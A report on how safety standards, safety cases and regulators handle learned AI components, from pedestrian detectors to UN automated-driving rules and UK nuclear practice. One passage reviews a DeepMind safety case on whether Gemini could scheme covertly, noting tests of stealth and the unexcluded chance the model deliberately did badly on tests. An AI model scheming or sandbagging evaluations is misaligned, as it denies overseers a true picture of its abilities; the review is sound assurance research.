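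ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024, listed as current), sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, developers can apply existing safety standards. In Class II, existing standards achieve only part of what safety requires, but developers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. In Class III, no known method would reduce the risk enough. The report's example of a camera-based detector in a car belongs to Class II.

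For components like this one, TR 5469 recommends that developers connect the hazard analysis to the data. They should check that the test pictures include every dangerous situation the analysis identified, with all reasonable variations and in sufficient number and diversity. They should also check that small, expected changes to a picture don't change the component's output. In an example about marking lane boundaries, two people mark each image independently and a third marks a random 10% of the images again. These checks are sensible, but the data will include wheelchairs only if somebody thought of them during the hazard analysis or when collecting the pictures. Putting the detector in Class II also indicates only that suitable methods exist, not how many pedestrians the detector will still miss.

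According to TR 5469, developers can either extract a human-readable account of what the network will do or judge it indirectly from how they built it. TR 5469 considers extracting an account generally more difficult, and most of its advice is about the indirect approach. Evidence about the development process is therefore more important for machine learning, even though many of the traditional processes are less useful there.

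ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both car standards to AI. Its life cycle begins with a safety argument and continues through requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring on the road. Developers must be able to trace the links between safety requirements and the data requirements that support them, in both directions. If they change the system after release, it needs new approval before it returns to use. The document therefore combines an argument about a particular system with prescribed work. It leaves room for further requirements on systems that keep learning after release.

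The TS 22440 series takes over the subject matter of TR 5469 and adds requirements, which a technical report doesn't contain. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, lists requirements on processes, methods, techniques and architectures. They cover AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says the series includes specific details on machine learning. Part 2 offers guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The scope of the series suggests that the committee still sees a place for prescribed measures, though the final text could also require an argument that the system is safe.

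### Can integrity levels be carried over?

Adler and Klaes think that new tables for machine learning, with a column of data checks and training methods for each SIL, would hardly work. The new measures for a given SIL should be as effective as the old ones, but the standards never stated how effective the old ones were, so a committee writing the tables would have no stated level of effectiveness to match.

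They also doubt that machine learning can reach the required failure rates. A SIL 4 function may fail on at most one demand in 10,000. In 2022, when they were writing, networks for common classification tasks gave wrong answers between one time in ten and one time in 1,000. Those error rates would fall within the bands for SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the comparison is a weaker objection to machine learning than it looks.

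An error rate per picture is also different from a failure rate per pedestrian. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in one picture out of 100, and the car takes ten pictures before it has to brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person ten times is negligible. But if they all come from one pedestrian in 100 whose clothing causes the network to fail, the detector will miss that person in all ten pictures. The error rate per picture is the same in both cases, but in the second the detector misses 1% of pedestrians altogether. Developers have to know which pictures cause the errors before they can judge safety from the error rate.

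Adler and Klaes would replace the tables with an argument about the particular system. The developer would first show that ordinary software could hardly do the job, then limit the damage from wrong answers, for example with plausibility checks. The developer would then have to support two claims about the remaining network: that each dangerous kind of failure is as unlikely as is reasonably practicable, and that its probability meets a stated target. Once the car is on the road, measurements would show whether the argument's assumptions hold. For instance, if the developer had assumed that wheelchair users are rare on certain roads, the cars could count them.

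Supporting a claim, with 99% confidence, that a network misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 takes about 4,600 encounters without a miss, provided the usual conditions for such tests hold. Each retrained network is also a new product, so earlier encounters count fully only if developers can show that retraining did no harm.

The experts at Adler and Klaes's workshop had the usual concerns that auditors may disagree about safety cases and that expertise is scarce. Machine learning makes the shortage worse, because very few people know both safety engineering and data science well. Suppliers may also not want to reveal how their components work, and a checklist can be quicker and cheaper than a safety case.

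### Starting from what the vehicle does

Nolte and colleagues think people blame AI for too much. Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional plan that pairs each design stage with a testing stage. Nolte and colleagues answer that much of the difficulty comes from the open road, where no developer can foresee every situation, even when the software is written by hand.

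They therefore begin with the behaviour of the whole vehicle, regardless of its technology. In their example, an automated car drives past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step into the road. The safety goal is to avoid hitting the pedestrian. They find that the car can behave dangerously by staying in its lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake, and that the developers never specified how it should treat hidden areas.

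Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. It needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car will hit them at 50 km/h even with a perfect detector, but it can stop in time from 30 km/h. A rule to slow down beside parked vehicles would therefore help the faster car, while training the detector on more photographs of pedestrians would not.

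Nolte and colleagues consider the network only after this analysis. If the car has to slow down for hidden areas, a network that perceives the street must recognise them, so the training data needs examples with those areas marked. The analysis gives the developers a reason for a data requirement they might otherwise have missed.

The approach keeps an important part of the knowledge view, because engineers who can't explain the network can still know what a car must do, how quickly it can stop and where people may be hidden. They still can't deduce that the network will recognise a particular hidden area, and somebody first has to think of the parked vehicles. Nolte and colleagues describe the example as hypothetical and acknowledge that nobody has yet fully connected this kind of analysis to the needs of AI components. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't make the connection either, because it assumes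 that developers have already analysed the vehicle and written its safety requirements.

### A hazard in a component without an ASIL

The rating system can also direct attention away from a learned component. Under ISO 26262, a malfunction that is mild, rare or easy to control may receive no ASIL. Engineers then rate the component QM (quality management), which means the standard requires no special safety measures. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that perception software rated QM can still contribute to serious accidents.

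In one case they work through, a car lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. The car is on a similar road close to a motorway, and its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or another object, although no part of it has broken.

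Under ISO 26262, they rate the possible injuries as severe, the situation as having a low probability and the event as normally controllable by the driver, which together give QM. Rating the probability one grade higher would have given ASIL A. ISO 21448 instead requires developers to assess the remaining risk whatever the ASIL, because somebody could be hurt and the driver might not regain control.

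Instead of carrying out that assessment, Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk is above the acceptable limit and then derive safety requirements. Their case is a good reason to analyse QM components, but it doesn't show that any real component with this rating is unacceptably dangerous.

The paper presents its requirements only as a proof of concept, but they show how easy it is to set the wrong numerical limits. One requires the software to judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is on a permitted road, with no more than one false judgement in ten hours. If the software makes five judgements a second, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 false ones in ten hours. Even at the stricter limit, a car travelling at 100 km/h would make one false judgement every 1,000 kilometres. The paper's example of a risk target is one undesired event per million kilometres, so at most one in 1,000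 of those false judgements could lead to such an event. A developer could meet every requirement on the list without showing that the proportion is that low.

### General-purpose AI

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, make more of the safety engineering process difficult than other learned components do. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides traditional safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings to arguing that the finished system is safe. Any learned component makes it hard to specify how the system works and to verify that it works that way. A general-purpose model also makes the earlier steps hard, including the hazard analysis, because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby think that black-box tests give very low confidence, and suggest adding a simple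 guard that engineers can check thoroughly. A reactor's protection system works this way, monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows without a detailed model of the core. But a guard needs a limit it can check, which is harder to state for a model that gives advice or writes software.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) compared a Google DeepMind safety case with practice in other industries. Google DeepMind argues in the case that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The published material contained informal accounts of possible threats, but no clear definition of the system, structured hazard record, numerical risk target or estimate of the remaining risk. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had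 such documents but kept them private, or whether it had used the case to decide on deployment. They also objected that the case relied on tests of the model without evidence about the company's processes and organisation. Although the reviewers favour safety cases, they asked for much of what a standard would have required.

The same review assessed Google DeepMind's tests of whether Gemini showed the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that scheming would require. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked expert-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack it in actual use. A deployed system may have tools, memory and information that the tests left out. The company had also not ruled out that the model deliberately did badly on the tests. A pedestrian detector is not suspected of doing this, but its test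 results have a similar limit, since they apply only to streets, weather and cameras like those in the test pictures.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained network. According to TR 5469, if people could explain all of a network's behaviour, developers could treat the network as Class I and apply the existing standards. In April 2026 Barrett and colleagues were still assessing Gemini as a black box. They asked for a description of where the deployed system keeps its knowledge, where its goals come from, where it makes plans and how people can intervene, and did not think reviewers had to wait for a full explanation. A partial explanation could also help with a pedestrian detector. If engineers found that the detector relied partly on the stripes of a crossing, they would know to test it on people who cross elsewhere.

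## How regulators combine standards with direct evidence

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case favoured arguments about particular systems, but they also wanted much of the routine evidence that a standard would have demanded. Some regulators already ask for both. They differ in what they accept as proof and in who has to understand the system:

| Regime | What counts as proof | Who has to understand the system |
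|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear regulation | A sound development process and independent checks of the finished product | The plant's operator, who needs the manufacturer's help |
| UN rules on automated driving | An audited management system, a safety case, tests and reports from the road | The manufacturer, and the authority that judges its case |
| EU harmonised standards | Compliance with a standard that the EU has recognised | Mainly the committee that wrote the standard |

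### Two legs in UK nuclear regulation

British nuclear operators must write a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. If a plant's safety depends on software, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects two bodies of evidence, known as legs. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls the first leg "production excellence". The operator must show that the developers followed accepted standards, worked under a quality management system and tested every function. People who had no part in specifying, designing or making the system must devise the tests that take place after installation.

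In the second leg, independent "confidence-building", a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with methods the developers did not use, and assesses whether the developers' tests were adequate. The two legs do not correspond exactly to process and product evidence, because the first includes product tests and the second includes a check of the process.

Extra strength in one leg may reduce what ONR expects from the other, but "both legs need to be sound". If the independent team finds many faults, the operator must have them corrected, look through the production process for similar mistakes, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This is sensible because if the team finds five faults and catches only half of those in a program, it has probably missed about five more.

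The operator must compensate for any weakness in the first leg with work aimed at that weakness. For example, it might run static analysis on code that the developers never reviewed properly. The same analysis can't also count towards the second leg unless the independent team does it differently, perhaps with another tool. Suppose each tool misses 20% of the faults. If the tools miss faults independently of each other, using both leaves 4% undetected, but running the first tool twice still leaves 20%.

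ONR also limits how much reliability an operator can claim. Without a robust justification, it generally treats a computer-based system as failing on about three demands in ten. With both legs in place, the best figure it currently considers justifiable for a single system is one failure in 10,000 demands, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Operators need several different systems to claim higher reliability. If the most important safety functions require such diversity and one of the systems is computer-based, at least one of the others should not be.

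Multiplying the failure rates of three control systems that each fail on three demands in ten gives a combined rate of 2.7%, but this is valid only if their failures are independent. Similar software may fail for the same reason in all three, so ONR normally accepts a combined figure of no better than about 10%.

ONR highly recommends statistical testing, which IEC 61508 does not require. According to ONR's guide, claiming a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence requires about 46,000 tests without a failure. At ten seconds a test, that takes a little over five days. ONR still wants the case for software to rest mainly on other kinds of analysis, because software reliability is hard to quantify. The 2023 guide made no technical changes to the previous edition, and its next major review is due in December 2026.

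### Who examines the certificate

Operators increasingly replace old instruments with "smart" ones, which contain a microprocessor that the user can configure but not reprogram. The vessel's pressure transmitter could be one. Manufacturers design most of these instruments for general industry, so British operators usually assess the first leg against IEC 61508. For the second leg, ONR gives an example of how the checks might increase with the importance of the device:

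| Safety class | Standard of production | Examples of independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | SIL 1 | Type and commissioning tests, maintenance records, data on earlier use, the manufacturer's reputation |
| 2 | SIL 2 | All of these, plus analysis of the source code and certification backed by evidence |
| 1 | SIL 3 | All of these, plus statistical testing, an independent functional safety assessment and a review of the tools |

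The source code is often a trade secret. In *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*, an ONR presentation, Parkes (2022) explains that operators often have to sign commercial and non-disclosure agreements to see the evidence. If the manufacturer still refuses to share it, the operator may be able to use the device in class 3 after a wider range of tests. In class 2, statistical testing may be an acceptable substitute.

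Parkes accepts that a certificate from an accredited test house can support either leg for a low-integrity component, but the operator must examine the evidence behind it and decide whether it applies to the intended use. For the vessel, the operator would have to notice that a correctly certified transmitter has too narrow a range. ONR allows operators to assess a device once and use it in several places if they record the assessment's limits and show that the device suits each place.

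This arrangement makes the operator responsible for knowing about equipment it did not design. In practice, it also gives the manufacturer a veto, because a company that sells few instruments to nuclear plants has little reason to reveal its code.

### Lost records and haphazard development

In *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* (2014), Guerra and Sheridan describe what happens when the evidence is incomplete. They work for Adelard, a British consultancy that has assessed smart instruments for the nuclear industry. The paper covers systems with modest reliability targets, such as one failure in 10 or 100 demands. Guerra and Sheridan think even the first leg should include evidence of how the product behaves, although some engineers might consider process evidence sufficient for these systems.

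To organise that evidence, they divide behaviour into attributes and make a separate argument for each. They used a set of these attributes to justify a system built on a programmable chip. Applied to the vessel's transmitter, some of them would raise questions like these:

| Attribute | Question about the transmitter |
|---|---|
| Timing | Does the reading lag behind the true pressure by more than half a second? |
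| Accuracy | How far can the reading be from the true value at 10 bar? |
| Fault detection | Does the transmitter notice when its sensing element has frozen? |
| Robustness | What signal does it send at 12 bar, above the top of its range? |
| Failure recovery | Does it detect and report a fault, for instance by raising an alarm? |

An assessor can answer most of these questions by testing the transmitter, even without knowing how its developers worked. The robustness question also leads to the flaw in the shut-off, because an assessor who asks what the transmitter sends at 12 bar will probably ask what the controller does with that signal.

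Guerra and Sheridan then compare two instruments whose documentation looks equally sparse. The first has been on the market for many years. Its developers followed what was good practice 20 years ago, but the company has archived or lost some documents, and the people who could explain them have left. Assessors can fill much of the gap with behavioural evidence by analysing the code, testing the instrument as a black box, and studying its service record and the faults users have reported.

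The second instrument lacks the same documents because its developers worked haphazardly and had no proper version control. Assessors could run the same analysis and tests and get equally good results, but they couldn't be sure which version the results applied to. Suppose the manufacturer changed the transmitter's noise filter three times without changing the version number. The assessor tests one unit 2,300 times, and the plant installs another whose filter delays the reading by two seconds instead of half a second. Even though the tests were sound, their results wouldn't apply to the installed unit. A long service record has the same problem, because it may combine the histories of all four versions.

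An assessor therefore has to find out why the records are missing. Guerra and Sheridan think an assessor who understands in general how the manufacturer worked can usually tell whether it at least attempted a disciplined process. They conclude that a product-based assessment needs two pieces of process evidence, an understanding of how the instrument was developed and confidence in the version control. For the second instrument, they say doubts about the process may be enough to undermine the case based on behaviour.

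Two of their other examples show how the two approaches support each other. In the first, an operator replaces old equipment "like for like". New technology is seldom a true copy and may affect the plant in unexpected ways, yet the people involved may see no need to write down requirements. A process-based assessment gives the assessors grounds to insist on documents, while a hazard analysis shows what the replacement could do to the rest of the plant. If part of the system, such as a PC running Windows, can't be justified directly, the analysts examine how it could fail and add protection around it. In the second example, the supplier of a new product doesn't know the nuclear industry's requirements. If assessors ask for documents early, they later have better material for an argument about behaviour.

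Guerra and Sheridan made these examples by combining real assessments and modifying them to illustrate typical problems. They don't report how many faults each kind of evidence revealed, and their employer sells this sort of assessment. But the point about version control doesn't depend on their experience.

*Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid, 2013) compares the two approaches on one example, the software of an aircraft's wheel-braking system. It describes how developers could build a safety argument for the software, then how they could gain assurance by following prescriptive guidelines. It concludes that the approaches complement each other. Even a team that follows a prescriptive standard needs an argument to explain how its evidence supports the claim that the software is safe. Such an argument would help narrow the inductive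 gap that Habli and colleagues had described. The researchers favour safety arguments, and their comparison shows that a team can use both approaches on the same software. They did not measure whether using both finds more dangerous faults than spending the same effort on one.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They cover systems that do all the driving within set conditions, such as on motorways, even if a person has to take over elsewhere. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, explains why the rules come in two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale,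 and participating countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides how much of it to adopt into national law.

Neither text had an immediate effect on the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote. But according to a legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, Regulation 185 will count as adopted only if no more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months, a period that ends in late January 2027.

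A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. It needs four kinds of evidence:

- **A safety management system.** This is the set of responsibilities and procedures by which the company finds and handles risks, from design to the end of the system's life. Auditors check it.
- **A safety case.** An authority or designated assessor reviews it.
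- **Tests.** The manufacturer tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It also has to show that its test environments are credible.
- **Monitoring in service.** The vehicle records safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer tracks how the system performs and reports significant events.

In the earlier example of a pedestrian hidden between parked vehicles, a manufacturer could run 10,000 simulations with different speeds, distances and lighting, then repeat 20 of them on a track. If the real car needs 12 metres to stop where the simulated one needed 9, the other 9,980 results are doubtful too. The authority audits whether the manufacturer's chosen situations cover what is reasonably foreseeable. It could ask, for example, why none of the simulated pedestrians used a wheelchair.

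The drafters chose to rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, explained this to the forum in March 2026, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft set no single required performance figure. The European Union's earlier rules for fully automated vehicles give a reason: these systems are so complex that the manufacturer's evidence of safety has to supplement tests. A fixed track test covers only a few situations, and developers who know them in advance can train a network to handle them well without making it safer elsewhere.

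Monitoring cars after they are sold can supply evidence that no practicable test programme could. Suppose that careful drivers have one serious crash in every 10 million kilometres. By the usual testing formula, a manufacturer would need about 46 million kilometres without such a crash to show with 99% confidence that its system does better. A hundred test cars each driving 300 kilometres a day would take more than four years to cover that distance, while 10,000 customers' cars each driving 30 kilometres a day would take about five months. However, other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and a software update may make some of the earlier kilometres irrelevant.

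Regulators would prefer to detect safety problems before a crash. The European Commission has tested possible warning signs on driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulators' working papers. The best reported indicator was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of crashes from normal driving. An indicator with that score might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one in 10,000 stretches of driving ended in a crash, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms for each crash. The indicator would therefore be a poor way to pick out individual dangerous events, but it could still show that a fleet was following other cars more closely after an update.

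### What the rules leave unsettled

Public criticism of the rules has been mild. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation" of the technology. Governments raised more specific problems in papers they submitted to the drafting group in autumn 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

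The United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. It asked whether the assessment section should be aligned with the rest, simplified or removed. In a system based on judgement, if the text gives no way to assess a requirement, one authority might accept a paragraph in the safety case while another demands a track test.

Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Salay and colleagues had advised against such designs in 2017. Japan sees advantages in them, including less dependence on detailed maps, but it worries that investigators will be unable to see how the system reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. It proposes to identify the issues first and then consider whether the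 rules need special requirements. Until then, a manufacturer can write a safety case for an end-to-end system but will have to rely heavily on monitoring the system and testing it from the outside. The manufacturer would find it hard to support a claim such as "the car slows down beside parked vehicles because it has recognised a hidden area".

Another British paper considers letting suppliers get a driving system approved separately from the car, so that authorities could avoid assessing the same system again for every model. But it warns that the requirements may be hard to divide between supplier and carmaker, that companies may withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility may become unclear. Codethink's engineers had similar doubts about certifying a component separately from the system it will be used in.

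The Netherlands has proposed an audited management system for AI, covering data, model development, testing and changes. It would remove the need to design tests for particular AI products and to reapprove every updated model. That would save a lot of work but move the regime back towards process evidence. Retraining can make a model worse, so somebody would still have to check the new version's behaviour.

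### Presumption of conformity in the EU

For many other products, the EU gives standards a stronger legal role. A law sets out essential requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies write detailed standards to match. Once the European Commission cites such a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that the product meets the law.

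Under the EU scheme, a manufacturer that complies with the standard knows that the authority will start by assuming the standard was enough. A small company that makes one machine doesn't have to invent a safety argument and hope that an inspector finds it persuasive. However, the authorities depend on the standards committee having understood the hazards of products that its members may never have seen. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, has to ask whether a certificate applies to its own plant.

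The EU's AI Act uses this route for high-risk AI systems. No one can use the presumption until the standards exist, and the committees writing them fell behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Under the proposal, the duties would apply no later than December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment, and no later than August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to a headline published alongside ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

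Adler and Klaes argue that committees have no stated level of effectiveness for new machine learning measures to match. If so, the delay is unsurprising, and the presumption may give legal certainty to a judgement whose technical basis is uncertain.

The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle law. Under that law, the EU already combines tests with evidence from the manufacturer, and Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add the UN Regulation to its approval system soon after the vote. The EU could therefore presume that one learned component is safe because its maker followed a standard, but ask for a safety case from the maker of a learned component used in a car.

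### The price of asking for both

Combining standards with direct evidence costs money that companies could spend on other safety work. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) surveyed the research on whether safety cases are worth their cost and found the evidence poor. Much of it consists of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. The finding is notable because all three researchers belong to the York group that helped to develop the method. They take seriously the rival view that engineers would achieve more by writing and following detailed standards for each field. They also point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are worth their cost.

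One proposal is to study how safety cases change what engineers do. The slow work of writing the argument may make engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that automates the writing to save money could lose the main benefit. Alternatively, the work may stay with a separate team and never influence the design. These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers could observe projects to see which one fits.

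Some of the duplication is deliberate, since a second check is useful mainly when it differs from the first. ONR tries to limit repetition. If the developers have carried out statistical testing, the independent team need not repeat it but must assess whether it was adequate. Even so, the operator of a class 1 system has to pay for the developers' evidence, the independent checks, and a review by people who did not carry out those checks of whether they were sufficient.

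All of these people need to be experts. An auditor can learn fairly quickly to check whether a test report exists and is signed, but to judge whether the tests support a claim about hidden pedestrians, they need to know about cars, statistics and machine learning. Habli and colleagues list an imbalance in skills between developers and assessors among the known weaknesses of safety cases. The manufacturer of an automated car may employ hundreds of specialists, while the authority sends a few people to review its safety case. They might then only check that every claim has a document attached, which is how the Nimrod's safety case could pass an independent adviser.

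Mutual recognition adds to the problem. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from another country. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. One capable authority can therefore spare the others much work. But if the granting authority misjudges a safety case, every country that recognises the approval can repeat the mistake, and a manufacturer may be tempted to apply wherever it expects the easiest review.

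Decisions based on judgement are also harder to predict. ONR acknowledges that there is no agreed general way to choose the independent checks for a smart device, and it assesses each choice case by case. For specially built systems, it wants operators to discuss their methods with inspectors early so that both sides can settle them for the length of the project. Even then, the operator may have to consider a safety measure that appears later if it promises a significant improvement.

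The UN's drafters are trying to make their rules more predictable through guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a document meant to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide and help authorities apply the rules consistently. The drafters still expected to restructure it in September, three months after the vote. In October, regulators and industry began workshops to compare how they interpret the rules and suggest amendments. In American aviation, similar efforts to make evaluators more consistent also made their assessments more prescriptive. China has already moved in that direction with a national regulation that builds on the global draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to the January minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).
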